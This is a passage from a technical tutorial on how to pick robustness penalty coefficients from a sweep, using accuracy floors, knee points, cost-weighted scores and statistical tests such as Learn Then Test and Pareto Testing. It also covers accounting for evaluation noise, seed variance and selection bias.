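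An accuracy floor suits applications where someone can say how much accuracy the task needs, but small differences in accuracy near the floor can change which setting is chosen. On the 500 images, β = 3 misses the 60% floor by five correct answers. Nandi and colleagues also evaluated the same configuration on all 10,000 test images, where it scored 60.26% and would have passed. Its radii on the full set, 0.783 and 0.742, were larger than those of β = 2 on the 500 images, so applying the floor to the full set might well have led to choosing β = 3.

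The wording of a floor can also change which settings pass. In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) compared ways of reducing social bias in text from language models. They reported each tunable method at its best point before task accuracy fell by more than 5% relative to an unmodified model, which scored 84.1%. The floor is 79.9% if they meant 5% of 84.1%, and 79.1% if they meant five percentage points. One method in their results scored 79.4%, which passes only if they meant percentage points.

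The floor is also useful for comparing methods. Nandi and colleagues argue that comparisons should hold clean accuracy fixed, because the same training setting can put two methods at very different points on their trade-off curves. At a noise level of 0.25, smoothing with Gaussian noise had an average ℓ1 radius of 0.430 and smoothing with uniform noise had 0.331, so Gaussian noise looked better. But the uniform version had ten points more clean accuracy. When they raised its noise level to 1.00, its clean accuracy fell to 75.2%, close to the Gaussian version's 76.4%, and its ℓ1 radius rose to 0.967. The same argument applies to penalty coefficients, since two methods that both use β = 6 may be at different points on their trade-off curves.

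All of these floors filter models after training. A floor can also be a constraint during training, which is a different method.

A weighted score makes the exchange rate between clean accuracy and robustness explicit, but only if the units are specified. Adding clean accuracy to the ℓ1 radius picks β = 3 when accuracy is a fraction but β = 0 when it is a percentage, because accuracy's range is then a hundred times wider and the radius has little effect on the sum. Adding clean accuracy to an average certified radius also counts mistakes twice, which the engineer may or may not want.

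This table isn't enough to calculate an expected loss, because it reports average radii and not how the radii are distributed. In the comparison at a noise level of 0.25, about 40% of images had a certified ℓ1 radius of at least 0.5 with Gaussian noise, and none did with uniform noise. If attackers can make changes of size 0.5, the relevant measure is certified accuracy at that radius, which can differ greatly between two models with the same average radius.

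### The knee and its axes

The knee is the point where a trade-off curve bends most sharply, so that moving either way gains a little on one measure and loses a lot on the other. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions of the knee, which do not always agree.

The version in the table above comes from the literature on optimising several objectives at once. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025), an engineering paper, scales both measures to between 0 and 1, draws a line between the two ends of the Pareto front and picks the point farthest from it. For clean accuracy and the ℓ1 radius, the line runs from β = 0 to β = 4, and the points for β = 2 and β = 3 are 0.27 and 0.14 from it.

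*Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) instead defines the knee by the worst trade-off. Each move from one point on the front to another has a ratio, which is the gain on one measure divided by the loss on the other. The largest ratio among the moves from a point is the strongest reason to leave it, and the knee is the point where this largest ratio is smallest.

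This knee moves when an axis is rescaled. The next table gives the largest ratio for each point on the ℓ1 front, with clean accuracy and radius measured in three sets of units.

| β | Accuracy as a percentage, raw radius | Accuracy as a fraction, raw radius | Both scaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.09** | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 2.4 | **0.53** |
| 3 | 42 | **0.42** | 2.0 |
| 4 | 267 | 2.7 | 12.5 |

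The models are the same in all three columns, but the knee is at β = 0, β = 3 or β = 2 depending on the units. With accuracy in percentages, the rule gives β = 0, which means no penalty. For example, going back from β = 3 to β = 2 gains 1.4 points of accuracy and loses 0.033 of radius, a ratio of 42. If accuracy is written as a fraction, the same gain is 0.014 and the ratio is 0.42.

Defining the knee as the point farthest from a line is safer, because stretching an axis multiplies every point's distance from the line by the same factor, so the farthest point stays the farthest. A logarithmic axis can still move the knee, because it bends the curve.

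The range of the sweep can also move the knee, because it sets the ends of the line. For clean accuracy and the ℓ2 radius, the line runs from β = 0 to β = 18 and the knee is at β = 2. Without the run at β = 0, the line would start at β = 2 and the knee would be at β = 4. Even with all the runs, β = 2 beats β = 4 only narrowly, by 0.455 to 0.452, and one more correct answer at β = 4 would have reversed the result.

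The ends matter because they set the slope of the line, which determines how this knee weighs radius against clean accuracy. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier proofs that the point farthest from the line also maximises a weighted sum, with weights given by the line's slope. The slope makes 0.01 of radius worth 0.21 points of clean accuracy in the ℓ1 case and 0.61 points in the ℓ2 case. The ℓ2 rate is about three times as high because the ℓ2 front happens to extend to β = 18, where clean accuracy is much lower, and not because anyone decided that ℓ2 robustness was more valuable.

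Picking the point nearest the top right corner depends more directly on the axes, so cropping the figure could change which point someone picks by eye. On a plot that just fits the twelve working models, β = 2 is nearest for both radii. Including the failed model at β = 24 stretches both axes. This shrinks accuracy differences among the working models more than radius differences, and β = 3 becomes the nearest point.

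Fayyazi and colleagues use a rule that favours weak intervention. Their method, COFT, runs a language model on a prompt and on a copy with words such as "Latino" or "he" masked, then mixes the two sets of scores for the next word. The coefficient λ sets the mix, where 0 uses only the original prompt and 1 only the masked one. The mixing happens during text generation, so changing λ does not require retraining. They plotted average bias against average task performance on validation data and chose the smallest λ within 2% of the knee, which was about 0.6.

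Preferring the smallest value makes sense when the curve is flat near the knee, since a weaker intervention is less likely to do unmeasured damage. Such a rule is reproducible only if it also specifies whether the 2% refers to the coefficient, a score or a distance on the plot. In Nandi and colleagues' sweep, measuring 2% from the knee's radius changes nothing, because the only smaller coefficient is zero and its radius is far lower. Measuring 2% from the highest radius is more useful there, because it gives β = 3 for ℓ1 and β = 4 for ℓ2 and so avoids the damaging choice of β = 18.

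The knee also depends on which results go into the average. For the language model LLaMA-2-13B, Fayyazi and colleagues selected λ = 0.60 from scores averaged over their benchmarks. Elsewhere they report that, for the same model, the knees found across nine separate tasks had a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.03. They take this small spread as a reason to use one λ per model, which is fair, but it doesn't settle whether that λ should be 0.4 or 0.6.

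### A value picked by eye

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in unusual detail how they chose a coefficient from a plot. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns a task from correct labels and then produces imperfect labels on new examples for a larger model to train on. Researchers then check whether the larger model ends up better than the small one.

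Pawelczyk and colleagues wanted to know whether robustness carries over in the same way. Their weak model had 14 million weights and their strong one 410 million, both from the Pythia family of language models. For adversarial robustness, they used six language tasks in which attackers had introduced typos or swapped words for similar ones. They trained with the mixture of clean and adversarial losses described earlier, where λ is the weight on the adversarial loss, and made their choices in this order:

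1. They trained the weak and strong models separately on correct labels at several values of λ. They plotted accuracy on the original text against accuracy on the attacked text and looked for the best trade-off in the top right corner. They chose λ = 0.3 for both models.
2. With the weak model fixed at 0.3, they varied λ for the strong model as it learned from the weak model's labels. They judged 0.3 a reasonable trade-off there too.
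3. With both values of λ fixed, they varied α, the weight on an auxiliary loss that encourages the strong model to trust its own confident predictions over the weak labels. They chose 0.1, which had the highest accuracy on both kinds of text.
4. They chose a warm-up period of 0.2 for α and six epochs of training in the same way.

They judged the models on the test subset throughout, which tends to make the chosen settings look better than they are. Tuning one setting at a time can also miss better combinations.

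One value of α was best on both measures, so choosing it required no judgement about how much robustness is worth. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues report in their sensitivity analysis that performance fell steadily as α increased. That would make the lowest value they tried the best, and a sweep ought to be extended when its best value is at the end of the range.

The choice of λ is harder to justify. According to the same analysis, adversarial robustness rose with λ, peaked at around 0.4 and then declined, while task performance fell throughout. A λ of 0.4 is therefore better than any higher value on both measures. Below 0.4, each increase in λ improves robustness but lowers task performance, so every value there lies on the Pareto front. A λ of 0.3 is defensible, but that description gives no reason to prefer it to 0.2 or 0.4. Which point is nearest the top right corner depends on how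 the axes are drawn.

A stated rule would have let readers check the choice of λ. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that their improvements in fairness and adversarial robustness never lowered task accuracy by more than 1.5%. They could have set that limit beforehand and chosen the most robust model within it. They also used the same kind of plot to pick their "strong ceiling", a large model trained on correct labels. This ceiling is the upper benchmark for the weak-to-strong models, so a different λ could raise or lower that benchmark.

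Their main conclusion depends much less on the exact value of λ. They say a weak-to-strong trend exists when the strong model is more robust than its weak teacher and the ceiling is more robust still. When they applied the penalty to both models, the trend held for adversarial robustness across the values of λ they tried. It also held for fairness and for robustness to unusual writing styles, but not for privacy. A sweep is good evidence for this kind of claim, because a pattern that appears at many coefficients cannot be due to one lucky choice.

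Sweeping λ with a single pair of models cannot show whether the conclusion holds for other model sizes. When Pawelczyk and colleagues replaced the weak model with one of 70 million weights, the trend for adversarial robustness no longer held for strong models of either 410 million or 1 billion weights. They suggest that a larger strong model may already be able to learn robustness without help, or that the gap in size between the weak and strong models matters.

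### Stating the cost of each error

If someone can put a cost on each kind of error, choosing a setting becomes arithmetic. In image classification, suppose that attackers alter a share q of the inputs and that every wrong answer costs the same. The best model is then the one with the highest expected accuracy:

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

This gives a different β for each range of q when applied to the ResNet10 sweep by Ma and colleagues, using robust accuracy under the twenty-step attack.

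| Share of inputs attacked | Best β in the sweep |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | 0.1 |
| 3% to 26% | 0.5 |
| 26% to 32% | 1 |
| 32% to 49% | 3 |
| 49% to 72% | 5 |
| 72% to 77% | 7 |
| Above 77% | 9 |

For deployment, the β = 9 that Ma and colleagues picked would be best only if attackers altered more than three quarters of all inputs, or if errors on altered inputs were much more harmful than ordinary errors. If attackers alter 5% of inputs but a mistake on an altered input is ten times as harmful, altered inputs get a weight of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the rest get 0.95. Altered inputs then have about 34% of the total weight, so β = 3 is best.

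The table also shows that any estimate of q between 5% and 25% leads to the same choice, so the engineer may not need a more precise one.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, build the cost of an error into training. They use reinforcement learning, in which a language model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

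p > λ / (1 + λ).

An ideal model would therefore answer when it is at least 50% sure at λ = 1, and at least 91% sure at λ = 10.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on hard competition mathematics, once for each of five values of λ. They then tested each version on 2,538 validation problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The last four columns of the table give the score per 100 answers, which is the number of correct answers minus the stated cost times the number of wrong answers.

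| Training λ | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 5 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 77.0 | 65.6 | 31.3 | −25.9 |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | **81.4** | **75.1** | **56.4** | 25.1 |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 79.7 | 73.7 | 55.5 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 76.6 | 71.4 | 55.7 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 60.1 | 57.4 | 49.1 | **35.4** |

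Each increase in λ lowers both the number of wrong answers and the number of correct ones, so no setting dominates another. Which of the five models is best depends on how much a wrong answer counts relative to a correct one. If wrong answers don't count at all, the λ = 0 model is best because it has the most correct answers. If a wrong answer counts as much as a correct one, the λ = 1 model is best, and if it counts ten times as much, the λ = 10 model is best.

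Training at the stated cost is a good starting point, but it does not always give the best model for that cost. In these results, the λ = 1 model also does best at costs of 2 and 5. In Mohamadi and colleagues' own published comparison, from a separate test with one fixed answer per problem, the matching model was again best at three of the five costs (0, 1 and 10). The λ = 1 model was best at a cost of 2, by 0.753 to 0.749, and the λ = 2 model was best at a cost of 5. The best model at a cost of 5 differs between the two tests, but the leading models there are within about a point of each other. An engineer who faces that cost loses little by choosing any of the models trained at λ = 1, 2 or 5.

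Their logic-puzzle experiments, which used a smaller model, show a clearer exception. The model trained at λ = 0 answered almost everything, and models became more cautious as λ rose to 10. The model trained at λ = 20 answered "I don't know" to every puzzle, which scores zero whatever the penalty for an error. At a stated penalty of 20, the λ = 10 model scored 0.559, far better than the model trained for that penalty. The λ = 0 model scored −2.36.

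The scores above don't penalize "I don't know", but in practice a person may have to answer the question instead. If each error loses 10 points, the λ = 10 model beats the λ = 5 model by 5.8 points per 100 answers, but it abstains 21 more times. If each abstention also loses more than about 0.27 of the value of a correct answer, the λ = 5 model is the better choice.

Training one model and stating the penalty for errors in each prompt would take less computing. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by training a model on randomly chosen penalties. Its rate of abstention rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. They also tried a model that reports its confidence, and discarded answers with confidence below λ/(1 + λ). That method needs no retraining when the penalty changes. It was about as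 good as the separate models when errors carried no penalty, but at a penalty of 10 it scored 18.6 points lower per 100 answers. For high penalties, training separate models and comparing them at the stated penalty was worth the extra computing.

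## Noise, selection bias and tests of the chosen setting

The selection rules above treat every measured score as exact, but a score depends on which inputs are in the test sample and on the training seed. Picking the best of several scores favours settings that got lucky, so the chosen setting usually looks better than it is.

### The evaluation sample

Suppose a model classifies a share p of all possible inputs correctly. On n inputs drawn independently, its measured accuracy varies around p with a standard error of

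√(p(1 − p) / n).

For an accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 inputs, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. It is about 2.2 points on 500 inputs and 0.5 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The true accuracy lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% on 1,000 inputs is consistent with a true accuracy between about 47% and 53%. In the randomized-smoothing sweep, which used 500 images, many of the differences in clean accuracy between neighbouring values of β are smaller than one standard error.

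The formula assumes independent inputs. Mohamadi and colleagues used 16 attempts at each of 2,538 mathematics problems, for a total of 40,608 answers. For the model trained at λ = 0, which got 88.5% right, the formula gives a standard error of 0.16 points if all the answers are treated as independent and 0.63 points if only the problems are. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the right figure lies between the two.

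The usual remedy is to resample whole problems. The engineer draws 2,538 problems at random with replacement, keeps all 16 answers to each, computes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of these scores estimates the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. The paper also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

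### Comparing two settings on the same inputs

The settings in a sweep normally face the same test inputs, and a good comparison makes use of that. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 52% on 1,000 images. If they had faced separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25 / 1,000 + 0.2496 / 1,000), or 2.2 points, and a gap of 2 points would tell us very little. On shared images, those that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. If only A is right on 20 images and only B is right on 40, the standard error of the difference is

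√((0.02 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.0077,

or 0.8 points, and the same gap is now 2.6 standard errors wide. Counting the disagreements leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen less than 2% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired analysis for language models. A language model also adds noise because it may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures this prediction noise separately from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise, while pairing reduces the noise from the questions. According to the paper, controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller this way. These analyses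 require the engineer to save each model's result on each input, because averages don't show where two models disagree.

### The training seed

The second source of randomness is the seed, which sets the network's initial weights, the order of the training images and the random starting points of the attacks. Two runs with the same β but different seeds therefore produce different models, and a larger test set does not reduce this variation.

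On CIFAR-10, repeated runs of adversarial training usually differ by less than about a point. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points in robust accuracy over five runs with ResNet-18. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) found about 0.5 points for two training methods, each run four times. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which compares single-step methods, the spread under AutoAttack over three runs was 0.12 to 0.68 points at radii of 2/255 and 4/255. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), where the attacker may alter only a few pixels, reports a similar 0.2 to 0.7 points.

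A standard deviation from three runs is itself very uncertain. If it comes out at 0.5 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.3 to 3.1. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) takes the small number of runs into account. For each of nine nonzero values of a training setting, α, the paper gives results from three seeds with the interval

mean ± t · s / √k,

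where s is the standard deviation over k runs and t is a multiplier that grows as k shrinks. For a 95% interval, t is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten. If s is 0.5 points, the interval is ±1.2 points with three runs, ±0.6 with five and ±0.4 with ten. Going from three runs to five therefore halves it.

Certified accuracy can vary far more across seeds than clean accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. They tried to certify 100 images per network with a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.057 points, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks trained to recognise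 frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation of certified accuracy was 11.8 points.

These networks were trained normally, with no robustness penalty, and networks trained for certification may well vary less. Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the largest gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and conclude that such gains are unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong, because those papers used other training methods. But none of the 11 gave a confidence interval, so readers can't tell how much of each gain was luck.

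Fine-tuned language models also vary with the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same data and settings could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

For a single run, the variances from the seed and the test sample add. With a seed standard deviation of 0.5 points and 1,000 test inputs at 50% accuracy, the total standard deviation is √(1.58² + 0.5²) = 1.66 points, nearly all of it from the test sample, so adding test inputs reduces the noise more than adding seeds. With 10,000 inputs, each source has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the total is 0.71, so extra seeds become worthwhile.

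### Why the best score is too high

Suppose five settings are equally good. Each measured score is then the same true value plus a random error, and the winner is the setting with the largest error.

With two settings and independent errors Z₁ and Z₂, measured in standard errors, the larger one equals (Z₁ + Z₂)/2 + |Z₁ − Z₂|/2. The first part averages zero. The difference Z₁ − Z₂ has a standard deviation of √2, and the average size of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the second part averages 1/√π, or 0.56. With k settings, the expected error of the winner is

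∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The next table gives the results, with the inflation in percentage points for 1,000 inputs at 50% accuracy.

| Equally good settings | Inflation in standard errors | Separate inputs | Shared inputs, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
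| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Testing every setting on the same inputs reduces the inflation because an unusually easy sample raises all the scores without favoring any one setting. If the errors of any two settings have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For models with 50% accuracy, ρ is one minus twice the share of inputs on which one model is right and the other wrong. The last column therefore describes models for which this share is 10%.

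Testing every run on the same inputs does not reduce the variation from seeds, because each run has its own seed. With 10,000 test images and a correlation of 0.8 between runs, the finite test set inflates the best of five scores by 0.26 points. Seed variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points raises the inflation to 0.64 points. On a large test set, most of the inflation may come from the seeds.

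In the ResNet10 sweep by Ma and colleagues, the six runs from β = 5 to β = 15 had an average robust accuracy of 44.93% under the twenty-step attack, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. If all six settings were equally good, the best score should still exceed the average by about 1.27 standard deviations, or 0.42 points. The winner, β = 9, exceeded it by 0.45 points, so chance alone could explain its lead. Picking the highest score inflates it much less when one setting is far ahead, because that setting would have won with almost any luck.

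*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) directly measures selection bias. The checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the CIFAR-10 test set had an error of 46.7%. Choosing the checkpoint on held-out training images instead gave a robust test error of 46.9%. The bias of 0.2 points is small, probably because checkpoints from one run share a seed and make mostly the same mistakes. Runs with different seeds and coefficients have more independent errors.

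Testing on fresh inputs can reveal that a model scored well only because of a lucky test sample. A lucky seed, however, may have produced a model that really is better than usual and will stay ahead on fresh inputs, but the next model trained with the same β won't have that advantage. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and checked whether the same seeds did well on both. The correlation was at least 96.6% at every radius on MNIST, but it fell to 31.1% at one radius on the Mars photographs. They take this as a sign that seeds that do well on some images may not do well on others. But each half had only 50 images, so sampling noise alone could have hidden much of the six-point spread among seeds at that radius.

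### Rare failures

Safety tests often look for failures that happen once in hundreds or thousands of trials, and here small samples are especially misleading. If a model fails with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that zero failures leave open at 95% confidence. For 300 trials,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

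or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/n, so to bring the bound down to 0.1% the engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Sweeping several settings makes it more likely that at least one will show no failures by chance. If five settings each fail 1% of the time and each gets 300 trials, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)⁵, or about 22%. An engineer who reports that setting as safe would be wrong, because its true failure rate is still 1%.

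Comparing two low rates takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each setting needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, this is 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or roughly 23,500 trials per setting. The better model would fail about 24 times and the worse one about 47 times. Telling 10% from 20%, which is also a doubling, takes about 200 trials per setting.

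Using the same prompts for both models can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the worse model fails on every prompt the better one fails on, plus an equal number of others, and roughly 8,000 shared prompts are enough. Even that is a lot for most sweeps, since testing seven coefficients would require about 56,000 answers. With 1,000 prompts, an engineer can still find out whether a setting fails often, but probably cannot rank settings that rarely fail.

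### Choosing, rerunning and reporting

Three steps, taken in this order, remove most of the bias.

1. Choose finalists on the selection set. A paired comparison with the best setting shows which others are too close to rule out, and these go through along with it. On a flat curve there may be four or five, and it makes sense to keep only two or three that differ clearly in β.
2. Train the finalists again with new seeds and compare their averages, still on the selection set. The original runs should not count towards these averages, because their high scores are the reason they are there.
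3. Apply the selection rule to the new averages, then evaluate the chosen setting once on the final test set. The report gives the mean over the new seeds, their standard deviation and the number of test inputs.

With three finalists and four new seeds each, the second step takes 12 runs, compared with 21 for the seven-coefficient sweep described earlier. An engineer with less compute could drop the middle finalist or use fewer seeds in the first pass.

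The last step works only once, because if the engineer dislikes the result and tries the second-best setting on the same images, the final test set becomes another selection set. An engineer who needs to deploy a single model can use the selection set to pick one of the reruns. Its score on the final test set is then a fair estimate of its performance.

### Learn Then Test

These steps produce a fair estimate, but many applications require evidence that the failure rate stays below a limit, such as 5%. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice of a setting into a set of hypothesis tests, one for each candidate.

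1. The engineer fixes the limit on the failure rate, the list of candidate settings, and δ, the tolerated chance of approving any setting that breaks the limit.
2. For each candidate, the hypothesis to refute is that its true failure rate is above the limit.
3. The engineer runs every candidate on calibration data, which played no part in training, and computes a p-value. This is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly at the limit.
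4. A correction accounts for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, approves a candidate only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates.
5. The engineer may pick any approved candidate, for example the one with the highest clean accuracy. If none passes, the method returns nothing.

The correction works because the chance of making at least one mistake is no more than the sum of the chances of each. With five candidates and δ = 0.05, each bad candidate has at most a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that any bad one passes is at most 5%. This holds even though all five are tested on the same inputs. The engineer can therefore use the same calibration data to choose from the approved list without weakening the guarantee. The winner's measured clean accuracy is still biased as described above, because the guarantee covers only the failure rate.

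In a penalty sweep, each candidate is a fully trained model with its own β. The calibration data serve as the selection set, but the p-values are valid only if the engineer has not already used those data, for example to pick checkpoints or learning rates.

Suppose that the limit is 5%, δ is 0.05, and five models face the same 1,000 prompts. One of them fails 30 times. If its true rate were 5%, the number of failures would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 50, and the exact p-value is

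P(at most 30 failures) = Σ from j = 0 to 30 of C(1,000, j) · 0.05ʲ · 0.95^(1,000 − j) ≈ 0.0013.

This is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, so the model passes.

The choice of test matters a great deal. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler p-value that is valid for any loss between 0 and 1:

exp(−2 · 1,000 · (0.05 − 0.03)²) = exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45.

With this p-value, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, the same model fails by a wide margin. No model with more than 2 failures in 1,000 could pass, whereas the exact test allows up to 34. Hoeffding's inequality is weak here because it ignores how little a rare yes-or-no outcome varies. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper combination of two bounds, which gives a p-value of about 0.0035, so the model passes, as it does with the exact test. The exact binomial test is the natural choice for counts of failures, and Farzaneh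 and Simeone (2026) recommend it in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* because it is typically much sharper than Hoeffding's bound.

### Testing in a fixed order

Bonferroni's threshold shrinks as the list of candidates grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed sequence testing, which avoids this. The engineer orders the candidates before looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can approve a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

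The following invented results continue the example, with larger coefficients giving fewer failures but also lower clean accuracy.

| β | Failures in 1,000 | Exact p-value | Bonferroni, threshold 0.01 | Fixed order from β = 16 down, threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0.95 | Fails | Not tested |
| 2 | 45 | 0.26 | Fails | Fails, stop |
| 4 | 38 | 0.043 | Fails | Passes |
| 8 | 30 | 0.0013 | Passes | Passes |
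| 16 | 24 | Below 0.0001 | Passes | Passes |

With Bonferroni, the engineer would deploy β = 8. Testing in order also approves β = 4, which has better clean accuracy. But the order matters, because testing would have stopped at once and approved nothing if it had started from β = 1, or from a coefficient so large that training had collapsed into a model that fails the test. As a precaution, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide δ among them.

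### Pareto Testing

In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022), Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues use the data to choose the order in which candidates are tested. They split the calibration data into two parts. On the first, they measure every candidate, remove the dominated ones, and rank the rest by p-value, starting with those most likely to meet the limit. On the second, they test the candidates in that order at level δ and stop at the first failure. From the settings that pass, they choose the one that does best on an objective with no limit, such as compute or clean accuracy. If there are several limits, they calculate a p-value for each and use the largest, so a candidate has to meet every limit to pass.

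The tests remain valid because the order comes from different data, but splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for testing. A model with the same 3% failure rate would have 15 failures in 500 trials, and its p-value would rise from 0.0013 to about 0.02. The model would still pass at a threshold of 0.05, but not at 0.01.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on the language model BERT, with 6,480 settings for skipping parts of its computation. They set limits on the loss of accuracy, allowed each limit to be broken at most 10% of the time (δ = 0.1), and repeated each experiment on 50 to 100 random splits of the data. On QNLI, a test of matching questions with answers, selection without a correction for multiple tests broke the limit more than 10% of the time, while the methods with a correction did not. On all five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings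 that needed less computation than those found by the other corrected methods.

All 6,480 settings applied to a single trained model, so trying another one took little compute. Bonferroni would have required p-values below 0.1 / 6,480, or about 0.000015. A penalty sweep has perhaps five to ten trained models, so the correction is mild. In the worked example, the model with 30 failures would still have passed if 38 models had been tested. For a small sweep, the exact binomial test with Bonferroni is often enough, and it leaves all the calibration data for testing.

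Farzaneh and Simeone apply Learn Then Test to something closer to a penalty sweep. They trained 12 simple classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, one for each combination of three input feature counts and four strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The limit was a 20% error rate and δ was 0.2. In the run they show in full, with 10,000 calibration images, the four classifiers with the most features had errors of about 16% and passed. Four others had errors between 20.1% and 20.2% and failed. They report that, over 100 random splits, choosing the classifier with the lowest error broke the limit 53% of the time, compared with 3% for Learn Then Test. This difference is hard to explain from the run they show, in which both methods choose the same classifier, so the BERT experiments are better evidence that a correction is needed.

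### Recent extensions

Farzaneh and Simeone also describe several newer versions, including their own 2025 method, reliability graph-based Pareto Testing. It replaces the single order with a graph, in which an arrow from one setting to another means that the first should be more reliable. If one branch fails, testing can continue along another. In a film review classification task with 100 candidate prompts, the method found shorter acceptable prompts than either Learn Then Test or Pareto Testing. But its guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected share of bad settings among the approved ones, which is less helpful to someone who will deploy only one of them.

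Adaptive Learn Then Test lets the engineer look at the results as they come in and stop early. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a low one by chance. The adaptive method works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is above the limit. The bettor starts with 1 unit and multiplies it after each trial by

1 + μ · (limit − loss),

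where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and μ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is above the limit, the bettor loses money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. With a limit of 5% and μ fixed at 0.4 in advance, each success multiplies the money by 1.02 and each failure by 0.62. After 970 successes and 30 failures, the bettor has about 130 units. The Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 requires 100, so the model from the worked example passes this test too. A model with a lower failure rate would get there in fewer trials.

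Other methods deal with scoring by an AI judge, which is cheap but makes mistakes. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) first compare the judge with human labels on a small sample to estimate the share of real failures it flags and the share of good answers it wrongly flags. They then convert the limit on real failures into a limit on flagged answers, and lower that limit to allow for uncertainty in both shares.

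Suppose a judge flags 90% of real failures and 2% of good answers. A true failure rate of 5% then produces 0.9 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4% flagged answers. If the engineer has 10,000 answers scored by the judge and 1,000 human labels, 50 of them failures, the formula lowers the limit on flagged answers from 6.4% to about 5.5% to keep the chance of wrongly approving the model at 5%. This lower limit corresponds to a true failure rate of 4.0%. A test with the 1,000 human labels alone would approve models up to about 3.9%, so the judge's 10,000 scores add almost nothing. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how often the judge flags good answers, and only more human labels can reduce it. Feng and colleagues likewise found that a judge improves on direct human evaluation only if it is accurate enough.

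### What the guarantee covers
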